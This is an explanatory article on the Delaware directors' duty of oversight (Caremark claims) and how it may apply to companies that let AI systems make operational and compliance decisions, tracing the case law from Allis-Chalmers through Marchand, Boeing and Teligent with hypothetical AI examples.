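# Directors' duty of oversight when companies are run by AI

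## What boards do and how shareholders can sue them

The duty of oversight, a rule of company law in the US state of Delaware, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system that reports to them on the company's central legal and safety risks. Lawyers call a suit for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware decision. Judges developed the duty for companies in which people do the work and other people report on it to the board. Many companies now give some of the work and some of the reporting to AI systems. Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that people can observe their outputs but nobody can fully explain the reasons for them. What the duty requires of directors at such companies is unsettled.

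### Who runs a company

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, the chief executive and other officers run the business from day to day under the board's direction. The bylaws or the board set the officers' titles and duties. The board hires and fires the senior officers, approves long-term plans and monitors the business. Boeing, the aircraft maker, had more than 150,000 employees and a board of twelve that met at least bimonthly, according to Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a Delaware judge's ruling on a suit against its directors. A board like this relies on other people's reports for nearly everything it knows about the factory floor.

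In Delaware and many other jurisdictions, shareholders fund the company but do not manage it, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers.

Section 141(b) adds that each director must be "a natural person". An AI system therefore cannot sit on a Delaware board, however many of the company's decisions it makes. The section on officers has no equivalent wording, though its drafters plainly assumed that each officer would be a person. Even if an AI system could be an officer, a Delaware company would still have human directors who owe the company duties.

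Directors' duties are governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, even if it does business elsewhere. Boeing assembles the 737 MAX in Washington state, for example, but its shareholders sued its directors in Delaware. About two-thirds of publicly traded US companies, and more than 60% of the Fortune 500, are incorporated in Delaware, according to an undated casebook chapter, *The Delaware General Corporation Law*. A few prominent companies, including Tesla, have left in recent years.

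### Care, loyalty and the clause that forgives carelessness

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) gives the standard definitions. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before making a decision and to act prudently. The duty of loyalty forbids any conflict between their duty and their self-interest.

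The duty of loyalty covers more than self-dealing. A director who never takes a dollar from the company can still be disloyal by acting in bad faith, which means consciously disregarding the duties of the job. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, explains that directors also cannot make the company break the law to earn a profit. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) describes two ways a board can breach its duty of oversight, both of which require bad faith. The board can have no reporting system at all, or it can have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Oversight falls under the duty of loyalty because of this bad-faith requirement.

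The business judgment rule protects directors when a decision merely turns out badly. Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest, and will not second-guess the decision unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption. The rule exists because shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors would take fewer if a judge could later punish them in hindsight. A shareholder who claims the board was careless has to show gross negligence, which Zurn describes as "conduct akin to recklessness".

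In 1986, during a crisis in liability insurance for directors, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the statute. It lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Under the Delaware Code, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts "not in good faith", knowing violations of law or improper personal benefits. Vick reports in *Cooking Caremark* that these clauses have become "ubiquitous".

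Suppose an insurer's board approves an AI system that will accept or deny customers' claims without human review. The directors spend fifteen minutes on the decision, read none of the test results and ask no questions. The system wrongly denies thousands of valid claims, and the insurer pays a $100 million fine. Even if a judge would call the directors' conduct grossly negligent, a shareholder who sues them for damages will lose, because the charter clause has removed their liability.

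In a variation on this example, the company's chief lawyer tells the board six months in that the system is denying claims the law requires the insurer to pay. The directors understand this and leave the system running because it saves money. They are acting in bad faith, and no charter clause can excuse that.

The two versions involve the same system and the same fine, but differ in what the directors knew and what they chose to do about it. A shareholder's lawyer who wants money from directors will therefore almost always try to plead bad faith or some other disloyalty. This is especially awkward with AI, because a board that does not understand its systems is most likely to fail through carelessness, which the clause excuses.

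Since August 2022, a charter has been able to exculpate certain senior officers as well as directors, but it cannot protect officers in suits brought on the company's behalf. The executive who bought the insurer's system without testing it could therefore still owe the company damages for gross negligence. But the board normally decides whom the company sues, so that executive might never be sued.

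### A derivative suit, step by step

When a company pays a fine, the company bears the loss, and its shareholders suffer only indirectly, as their shares lose value. The legal claim against whoever caused the loss therefore belongs to the company. The board controls that claim as it controls any other company asset, but directors are unlikely to order a suit against themselves.

A derivative suit gets around this by letting a shareholder sue on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders brought such a suit against Boeing's directors. In March 2022, the court approved a settlement that provided for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and changes to how its board oversees safety.

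Before suing, the shareholder must either ask the board to bring the claim, which lawyers call making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Shareholders in oversight cases usually try to show futility. To do so, their complaint must give specific facts rather than general accusations. Shareholders often gather these facts beforehand by using a statutory right to inspect company records.

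The current test of demand futility comes from the *Zuckerberg* case. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to its shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it went on to pay over $68 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover that money, without making a demand first. The Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court for company disputes, dismissed the suit in 2020. The Supreme Court agreed, and adopted the lower court's three-part test for all such cases. A judge now takes the directors in office when the suit begins, one at a time, and asks of each whether that director:

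1. received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
2. faces a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims; or
3. lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

Answering yes to any of these questions disqualifies a director from judging the demand. If at least half the board is disqualified, which would be six of the twelve directors at Boeing, the shareholder can sue without first making a demand.

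In a typical oversight case no director has profited personally, so the parties mostly argue about how likely the directors are to be held liable. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors face no substantial likelihood of liability on a claim the charter exculpates, so such a claim cannot excuse demand. A shareholder who can prove only carelessness therefore cannot recover damages from the directors or take control of the claim from the board. The court reasoned that derivative suits upset the balance of power between directors and shareholders, so judges should not excuse demand lightly. That reasoning is fair for most corporate disputes, but the rule means that a shareholder needs specific facts suggesting bad faith before getting any power to question the directors.

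The demand rule can also protect officers, even though exculpation does not cover them in these suits. If most of the board could judge a demand impartially, the board decides whether the company sues the officers.

Boeing's more recent case took more than two and a half years from the accident to dismissal. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off one of the company's jets at 15,000 feet, because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders obtained board records, and some of them sued first in a federal court in Virginia, which sent them to Delaware to bring their oversight claims. They filed there in February 2025 and amended their complaint that August, with ninety-five pages of allegations drawn from reports to the board and its committees. The defendants moved to dismiss in September. At that stage a judge accepts the specific facts in the complaint as true, draws reasonable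 inferences in the shareholders' favour, and asks whether they would be enough for the case to proceed. Zurn heard argument in May 2026 and dismissed the suit on 13 August, including the claims against thirteen officers. The ruling was based entirely on demand futility.

If a suit survives the motion to dismiss, discovery follows, in which each side must hand over documents and have its witnesses answer questions under oath. Trial would come next, but most surviving cases settle. In the suit over the 737 MAX crashes, the judge let the claim against the directors proceed in September 2021, and the parties had signed a settlement by November. Yehonatan Shiman, in a September 2026 article listed on Columbia Law School's *duty of oversight* page, writes that a Caremark claim involving a public company's director went to trial in July 2025 for perhaps the first time. In that case, shareholders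 of Meta (formerly Facebook) sought $8 billion, and the parties settled on the second day of trial.

So nearly everything Delaware judges have held about oversight comes from rulings on complaints. They have often decided whether alleged facts would amount to bad faith, but have very rarely heard the directors testify.

### What "decisions made by AI" covers

Companies use AI in at least three ways that bear on a board's duties, and one company may well use it in all three.

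AI is most familiar in operations, where AI systems approve loans, set prices, answer customers and write software. Some of these systems are AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and take actions with little human direction. An AI system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, as with the insurer's denied claims.

AI can also propose strategy, such as which markets to enter or which rival to buy. The directors still have to approve the big decisions. But if they approve whatever the system recommends because nobody in the boardroom can challenge its analysis, the system is effectively setting the strategy.

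The most important use of AI for oversight is compliance. A company can have AI check transactions, staff messages or safety records for violations, and then choose or summarise what the board will see. Under Boeing's procedures, directors were supposed to hear of a significant safety incident within 24 hours of the company learning of it, or as soon as reasonably practicable. If an AI system decided which incidents were significant and wrongly screened one out, the directors would never hear of it, and it would be hard to argue that they consciously disregarded a warning. A claim against them would have to rest on how they set up and monitored the system.

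About a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, lawyers at Alston & Bird describe companies as having "overwhelmingly embraced" AI, mostly without governance structures to match. The lawyers probably have larger companies in mind than the Census Bureau does. Neither source gives the number of companies in which AI makes decisions rather than helping employees with their work, but that number is presumably a good deal smaller.

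### No Delaware ruling yet

As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI oversight, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Lawyers at Akerman reported the same in June in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. No such ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. Commentators therefore infer how the duty of oversight applies to AI from cases about other things, such as aircraft.

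Shareholders have started to sue over AI in California federal courts. In August 2026, one brought a derivative suit against Apple's directors and executives, alleging that they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop the company's AI, as Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports. A November suit against the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, alleges that the directors ignored warnings about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. These are only allegations so far, and they concern how the companies built AI rather than what they let AI decide. But Alphabet is a Delaware company, and courts in other places generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to claims against directors, so a California court could be the first to apply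 Delaware's duty of oversight to AI.

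## The duty to monitor and the requirement of bad faith

A court in Delaware or California that applies the duty of oversight to AI will start from four Delaware decisions from 1963 to 2006. In 1963 directors did not need a compliance system unless they had reason to suspect wrongdoing. By 2006 they had to try to have one, but a shareholder could hold them liable only by showing that they knew they were failing in their duty.

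### Allis-Chalmers: no duty without suspicion

Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment, had more than 31,000 employees, 24 plants and annual sales above $500 million. It left most pricing to department managers. From 1956, some of its employees conspired with rival manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees, none of them directors, pleaded guilty to eight indictments.

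Shareholders brought a derivative suit to recover the company's losses from its directors. They found no evidence that any director had known of the conspiracy, so they argued that the directors should have had a system for catching it. They also pointed to two 1937 government decrees in which the company had agreed not to fix prices on some of its products. But only three directors knew about the decrees, and those three had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the decrees forbade.

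In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors, holding that they could trust their subordinates' honesty until something gave them cause for suspicion. Until then, they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". The company's size counted in the directors' favour, since fourteen people who met about once a month could not know 31,000 employees. It also helped that they acted once they had grounds for suspicion. Newspapers reported on identical bids in 1959, a grand jury subpoenaed employees that November, and by the following February the company's lawyers were holding meetings about antitrust law with staff in the exposed departments.

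The Delaware Supreme Court said directors would still be liable for recklessly trusting an obviously untrustworthy employee, or for ignoring obvious danger signs "either willfully or through inattention". That last phrase is stricter than today's law, under which inattention alone is not enough for liability. But the court did not require a board that saw no danger signs to look for them. Under that rule, directors could put AI in charge of every regulated activity in the company and do nothing to monitor it until danger signs appeared.

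### Caremark: a duty to try

Caremark International provided health care, much of it to patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's insurance programmes for older and poorer people. Federal law forbids paying anyone to refer such patients. Caremark had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom prescribed its products. The contracts were legal in themselves, but they could easily hide kickbacks. In 1994 a grand jury alleged that a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark sold. The company eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements.

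Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to settle. The directors would pay nothing, but Caremark promised changes such as a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year. A judge had to approve the settlement as fair, so William Allen, the head of the Court of Chancery, had to estimate how strong the shareholders' claims were. He called them "extremely weak". Caremark had an internal audit plan, an ethics hotline and a contract guide that lawyers reviewed most years, and experts had told the board that its practices were lawful, if contestable. Allen approved the settlement and awarded the shareholders' lawyers $869,000 in fees and expenses.

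The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) is famous for the reasoning that led Allen to this modest result. He read *Allis-Chalmers* narrowly, to mean only that directors may assume employees are honest when the directors have no grounds to suspect deception. He did not think it allowed a board to go without a reporting system, and he doubted that the Delaware Supreme Court would say so in 1996. That court had been taking the role of boards more seriously, especially in takeover cases. A board also cannot supervise a company without timely information. Finally, federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 had sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime, while offering reductions that gave companies a strong reason to have compliance programmes. Allen thought any rational director acting in good faith would have to take that into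 account.

Allen concluded that directors must therefore try in good faith to make sure that the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment, and no system will catch every violation. Only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would establish the lack of good faith required for liability. His example was a board that utterly failed to try to have a reporting system. He thought this demanding test was probably good for shareholders, because capable people would be more willing to serve as directors and would still have a reason to do the job properly.

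The shareholders had pleaded a breach of the duty of care, and Allen analysed the claim as one. Caremark's charter contained an exculpation clause, which the directors' lawyers said would have defeated the suit. Allen mentioned such clauses in a footnote but did not need to resolve the point. If oversight had stayed under the duty of care, these clauses would have prevented shareholders at almost any large company from collecting damages for oversight failures.

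### Disney: what bad faith means

In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz, one of Hollywood's most powerful talent agents, as its president on a five-year contract. It fired him after fourteen months, with a severance package worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued the directors and lost after a 37-day trial.

The shareholders were attacking a decision the directors had made, so this was not an oversight case. But on appeal they argued that directors act in bad faith whenever they make an important decision without enough information or deliberation. The judges had to decide whether that was right, and they used the occasion to explain a concept they considered "relatively uncharted".

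In *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court classified directors' misconduct by state of mind. A director who means to harm the company plainly acts in bad faith, while one who is grossly negligent but means no harm does not. The court held that a director in between, who intentionally neglects the job with "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", also acts in bad faith, even if the director wishes the company well.

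The court excluded gross negligence from bad faith mainly because the legislature had already distinguished the two. Exculpation clauses depend on that distinction, and so does section 145 of the corporation statute, which lets a company pay directors' legal costs, and some of their liabilities, only if they acted in good faith. If every grossly negligent act were also in bad faith, directors would lose both protections in just the cases where they need them.

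The judges also described how a model board would have handled the Ovitz contract. Disney's directors had not met that standard, but they still won the case. *Disney Affirmed*, a note by Potter Anderson, a law firm that had represented one of the defendants, recommends the judges' description as guidance for lawyers who want to keep their clients out of court.

### Stone v. Ritter: oversight becomes a matter of loyalty

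Five months later the same court considered an actual failure of monitoring. In 2000 a lawyer and an investment adviser who were running a Ponzi scheme asked a Tennessee branch of AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, to hold accounts for their investors. At least one employee suspected illegal activity, but the bank did not meet the federal deadline for reporting it. The scheme came to light in 2002, when investors stopped receiving their monthly interest. In 2004 AmSouth paid a $40 million fine and $10 million in civil penalties.

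AmSouth's shareholders conceded that the directors had seen no warnings, but argued that the board had never set up the controls that would have produced any. Their own complaint, however, relied on a report by the consultants KPMG that described many controls. AmSouth had a compliance department of nineteen people, a committee to oversee suspicious activity and, since 1998, an officer in charge of money-laundering compliance. The officer had briefed the board in each of the previous five years, and a board committee reviewed the programme every quarter.

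In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit, writing that the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The suit failed even though a bureau of the US Treasury had concluded that AmSouth's programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". A regulator can find a board's oversight inadequate without showing that the directors knew they were neglecting it.

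The court approved Allen's test but moved it to the duty of loyalty. It reasoned that a sustained failure of oversight matches the conscious disregard that it had called bad faith in the Disney case. Directors must act in good faith to be loyal, so a director who consciously neglects oversight breaches that duty. *The Convergence of Good Faith and Oversight*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this as the point where the law on good faith met the law on monitoring employees.

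The move helped shareholders because exculpation clauses no longer blocked damages. But it also hurt them, because they now had to prove what directors knew, whereas Allen had written of violations that directors "should have known" about.

### The two forms of claim

The Delaware Supreme Court defined two ways for directors to become liable. In an information-systems claim, a shareholder must show that:

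1. the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls"; and
2. they knew that they were not discharging their duties.

In a red-flag claim, the shareholder must show that:

1. the company had a reporting system or controls;
2. the directors "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so cut themselves off from learning about problems that needed their attention; and
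3. they knew that they were not discharging their duties.

Shareholders usually try to prove a red-flag claim with a warning that reached the board. The definition also seems to cover directors who deliberately never open the reports they receive. In either form, the failure must also have caused the company's loss, although Allen noted that the directors might have to prove that it did not.

The words "utterly" and "any" make an information-systems claim very hard to win against a board that has taken some steps. The AmSouth programme had serious faults but was still more than enough to meet the standard. Such claims can succeed, however, as in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream.

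### What the directors must have known

Ordinary negligence means being less careful than a reasonable person would have been. Someone suing over a car accident needs to show only that the driver was negligent in this sense, but a director whose only fault is ordinary negligence does not breach the duty of care, let alone the duty of oversight.

Gross negligence is harder to distinguish from bad faith than it looks, because both can involve a conscious choice. In the latest Boeing ruling, Zurn likens gross negligence to the statutory definition of recklessness, under which a person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it. A director acts in bad faith when she consciously disregards a duty. Suppose a director votes to launch an AI system before anyone has finished testing it. She knows it may misfire, but she honestly thinks the company needs to move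 fast. She may be reckless, but she is probably not acting in bad faith, because she believes she is doing her job. A colleague who knows the board ought to check whether the system is legal, but can't be bothered, is probably acting in bad faith.

The trial judge in the Disney case at one stage described bad faith as a "we don't care about the risks" attitude, and the Delaware Supreme Court saw no difference in substance between that and conscious disregard of responsibilities. A director who has weighed a risk badly is therefore safe from an oversight claim, while one who is indifferent to it may not be. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside the boardroom. Directors rarely admit to indifference, so a shareholder has to persuade a judge to infer it from what they did and failed to do, and the judge starts by presuming that they acted in good faith.

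An honest effort that fails is not bad faith. *Recent Delaware cases clarify Caremark oversight duties for directors and executive officers*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, describes a suit against the directors of McDonald's. The directors had worked with management on responses once they learned of the red flags, and the judge dismissed the claim. He wrote that bad faith requires more than showing that directors "responded in a weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent manner". In a related ruling, he held that executive officers owe a comparable duty of oversight, so executives who run a company's AI systems may face such claims too. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many boards, calls a documented good-faith effort "a bulwark against Caremark liability".

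Neglecting oversight is only one way to act in bad faith. The law professor Robert Rhee lists four in *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith*, an October 2026 article on Columbia Law School's blog: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, violation of the duty of oversight, and corporate waste. Waste means giving up the company's assets for so little that no sensible businessperson would call the exchange fair. Disney's shareholders argued unsuccessfully that the Ovitz payout was waste.

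Rhee treats each form as a distinct legal theory, so a shareholder who sues over an AI system would need to decide which one fits the facts. The insurer's board knowingly broke the law, like the directors accused in the Massey Energy litigation, because it understood that its system was unlawfully denying claims and left it running to save money. If the same directors had deliberately avoided finding out what the system was doing, the case would be about oversight. The boundary is not settled, because Rhee puts deliberate law-breaking for profit in a category of its own, while Zurn describes it as the most extreme on a spectrum of Caremark claims.

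### Three boards and one AI system

Three hypothetical banks each adopt an AI system to screen payments for money laundering and decide which to report to the authorities. At each bank, the system misses thousands of suspicious payments, and the bank pays a $50 million penalty. All three charters have an exculpation clause. The analysis below is inferred from the decisions about human employees.

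**The careless board.** At the first bank, the directors approve the system after a twenty-minute discussion. None of them reads the test results or asks how often the system misses something. A shareholder who sues them for damages will probably lose. They did set up a way of monitoring legal compliance, and they believed, without checking, that it would work. At worst they were grossly negligent, like the insurer's board that spent fifteen minutes on its claims system, and the charter clause protects them. A judge might not even find gross negligence. Disney's compensation committee considered the Ovitz contract at a one-hour meeting that also covered other business, and its members saw a summary of the terms but no draft. The courts found no gross negligence, but two of the members had worked on the terms for weeks beforehand.

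However, the first board could lose its protection. The twenty-minute discussion was an attempt to set up a system, but the directors must also monitor it. If they knowingly ignore every report on its performance for the next three years, they start to look like directors who "consciously failed to monitor".

The second bank's executives choose the system, and the directors approve the purchase as one line in a technology budget. The directors never ask whether this system, or anything else, monitors the bank's compliance with the law. No committee is responsible for monitoring compliance, and nobody reports to the board on it. These directors face a serious risk of liability on an information-systems claim.

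The directors have two defences. The first is that the bank had a monitoring system, since the executives had bought one. But the duty requires directors themselves to try to ensure that information reaches them, and these directors made no such attempt. AmSouth's directors won because they had approved policies, delegated the work and received regular reports.

The directors' better defence is that they never thought about the duty. A shareholder has to show that directors knew they were not doing their duty, and someone who has never thought about a duty cannot consciously disregard it. The shareholder would respond by citing Allen, who wrote that an utter failure to attempt oversight will itself establish a lack of good faith. It is also hard to believe that a bank's directors do not know that banks must watch for money laundering. I would expect a judge to infer that knowledge in the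 case of directors who had sat on the board for years, but perhaps not in the case of one who joined a month before the penalty.

**The board that ignores a warning.** The third bank's directors spend several months carefully choosing their system. A year later, the head of compliance tells them that it missed four in ten suspicious payments in a test, so the bank is almost certainly failing to file reports that the law requires. The chair thanks her, the board moves on to discuss the dividend, and nobody raises the matter again.

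This is the strongest of the three cases, and the care taken over the original choice is no defence. The trial judge in the AmSouth case, whose words the Delaware Supreme Court quotes, looked for evidence that a board knew its controls were inadequate, knew that illegal activity would result, and chose to do nothing. Here the shareholder can find evidence of all of this in a single meeting.

The directors could have protected themselves with little effort by telling management to fix the system and report back in three months, even if the fix had then failed. A better board might have switched the system off or put people back on the job, but under the McDonald's ruling even a grossly negligent response is not bad faith. The instruction would have to be sincere, because directors who order a fix they know is useless, so that the minutes show they did something, are still consciously disregarding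 their duty.

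## Reporting systems and mission-critical risk

To win an information-systems claim, a shareholder has to show that the directors utterly failed to set up a reporting system. For years after *Stone v. Ritter*, this looked nearly impossible because almost every large company has some compliance staff and reports. In Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), the retired law professor Charles Elson recalls that nobody expected a board to "get caught in the trap". In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, and explained which risks a board must have a system for.

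### Blue Bell: reports that stopped at management

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it made, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

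Jack Marchand, a shareholder in Blue Bell Creameries, used his right to inspect company records, and in August 2017 he sued two executives and the board. He alleged that listeria had contaminated all three of the company's factories, according to *Blue Bell Creameries USA, Inc*, an account by his lawyers, Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith.

The Court of Chancery dismissed Marchand's suit in 2018. The trial judge noted that regulators watched Blue Bell closely, and that the company had a sanitation manual and written procedures for customer complaints. The vice president in charge of the plants reported to the chief executive, and both reported regularly to the board. The judge thought Marchand's complaint was that these controls had not worked, and he called that "not a valid theory", according to McCormick's (2025) account in a later oversight ruling, *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*.

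In June 2019 five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal. Blue Bell's managers did have food-safety controls, but the complaint supported an inference that the board had none of its own. Hunton's *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* quotes the court's list of what was missing. In plainer words, Blue Bell had:

- no board committee responsible for food safety;
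- no rule that managers had to tell the board about food-safety practices, risks or reports;
- no schedule for the board to consider those risks, such as every quarter; and
- no sign in the board's minutes that it discussed food safety regularly.

According to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), managers received reports of listeria that never reached the board, though they did pass on some favourable news about food safety.

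The directors argued that Blue Bell had complied with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of food and medicines. Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019), in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, explain why this argument failed. Food rules mostly govern what happens in the factory. A company can follow them, at least on paper, without anyone informing the board, so compliance is not evidence that the directors are monitoring. Managers' regular briefings to the board on operations did not help the directors either. Managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting, and the court reasoned that if this were enough, the duty of oversight would be "a chimera".

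The court also said that if a board makes no effort to stay informed about "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", a judge can infer that the board did not try in good faith. Blue Bell was a "monoline" company, meaning it had one line of business, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) points out.

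This inference makes it easier to show that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A director might honestly overlook a minor labelling rule, but it is much harder to believe that the directors of a company that sells only ice cream never realised somebody should check whether it was safe to eat. The same reasoning would count against the hypothetical bank directors who never asked whether anything was monitoring for money laundering.

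### The trial

In 2019 the court ruled only that Marchand's complaint was strong enough to proceed. Blue Bell then appointed a special litigation committee, a small group with the power to decide what the company should do about the suit. The committee investigated and chose to pursue the claims, but in 2024 it handed them back to the estate of Marchand, who had died in 2022. Prosecutors separately charged Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, who pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine.

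Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, a judge of the Court of Chancery, heard five days of evidence between 24 February and late March 2026. Bloomberg Law calls the case the court's first oversight trial. The trial of Meta's directors had ended early in a settlement of $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law.

Kruse testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed plant inspection reports, and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). But Andy Kollman, the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, said that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s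 Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reports that Cook pressed witnesses about sanitation complaints from the US Army, a major customer.

Kollman's evidence is very bad for the chief executive, but it could help or hurt the other directors. If nobody told them about the 2011 tests, they did not knowingly ignore a warning. But if nobody told them because they had never asked anyone to report such results to them, that is the kind of failure alleged in Marchand.

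Companies often use insurers' money to settle suits like this one. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) explains that Blue Bell's directors and officers had no such cover. This may be part of the reason the case went to trial. A week after the trial ended, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", but noted that their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

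Cook does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. He could be the first judge to decide, after hearing directors testify, what evidence proves bad faith in a case about a missing reporting system.

### Clovis and Boeing

In October 2019 a Court of Chancery judge applied *Marchand* to Clovis Oncology, a drug developer that had no products on the market during the events in question. Shareholders alleged that managers had exaggerated how well a lung-cancer drug worked by counting patient responses that the clinical trial's rules did not allow.

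The information-systems claim failed because Clovis had a board committee responsible for FDA compliance, and the directors reviewed detailed reports on the trial at every meeting. But the red-flag claim survived because those reports were detailed enough to show the directors what was going wrong. The judge wrote that a board must oversee more rigorously where outside regulations govern the company's mission-critical operations.

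In September 2021 Zurn, who later dismissed the suit over the door plug, let shareholders continue their suit against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

The shareholders described a Boeing board much like Blue Bell's, with no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular discussion of the subject, and managers who decided what to report about it. Zurn allowed an information-systems claim on these allegations. She also allowed a red-flag claim because the directors had learned of the first crash, discussed it, and decided against an internal investigation. The $237.5 million settlement followed.

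MCAS was ordinary software, not AI, but the Boeing case is probably the closest a Delaware court has come to an oversight claim about decisions made by a machine. Zurn's reasoning depended on whether the directors had arranged to hear about safety at all, not on whether they could have understood the software. Directors can make those arrangements without knowing how to program.

### Teligent: the missing slide

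Teligent, a New Jersey company, made generic skin creams and injectable drugs. It needed the FDA's approval to make each product, and the FDA could refuse approval if the factory broke its rules. No board committee was responsible for FDA compliance. The audit committee met 30 times between 2017 and 2021, and its minutes never mention the FDA.

FDA inspectors arrived unannounced in September 2016 and wrote up five problems. The board met within days. Before the meeting, the chief executive emailed the chief scientific officer, suggesting that the board presentation should probably mention the inspection. "My view is no," the scientific officer replied, and neither the slides nor the minutes mention the inspection. The minutes first record the board discussing FDA inspections more than a year later, when the chief executive said he did not expect any harm to future approvals.

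FDA inspectors listed six potential violations at Teligent in 2017, ten in 2019 and fifteen in 2021. In November 2019 the FDA told the company that its drugs were legally "adulterated". Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

The administrator of the bankrupt company took over a shareholder's suit and ran it in the company's name. He therefore did not have to satisfy the demand rule, and he could read the managers' emails. He also had to show only that liability was reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than shareholders must meet in a derivative suit. Without these advantages, an ordinary shareholder with the same complaint might have done worse.

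In September 2025 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, let the information-systems claim against Teligent's directors proceed, writing that the company's arrangements were "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". The directors argued that they had learned of FDA inspections and letters, but McCormick answered that this showed only that managers could tell the board about particular problems when they chose to. Under *Marchand*, a board that lets managers choose whether to report on a central compliance risk does not have an adequate system.

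The judge dismissed the red-flag claim against Teligent's directors. Managers had decided what the board heard about the FDA's findings and how serious they sounded, so it was hard to infer that the directors had recognised a warning and ignored it. The same weak reporting that supported the information-systems claim therefore undermined the red-flag claim. At Clovis, the board's detailed reports defeated the information-systems claim but made the red-flag claim possible.

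Claims against two Teligent officers also survived. In June 2026 the directors asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the documents proved they had not utterly failed to set up a system. McCormick (2026), in *Alfred T. Giuliano as Plan Administrator for VJGJ, Inc. v. Jason Grenfell-Gardner*, refused that August because the facts were in dispute, but let them argue that part of the suit was filed too late.

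### What makes a risk mission-critical

Delaware judges have not written a checklist for mission-critical risk, but in each of these cases the company risked breaking the law or hurting people, not merely losing money on a lawful decision. The risk also concerned what the company mainly sold. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, and Clovis's future depended on getting a drug approved. McCormick wrote "If no products, then no revenue" to explain why FDA compliance was so important to Teligent.

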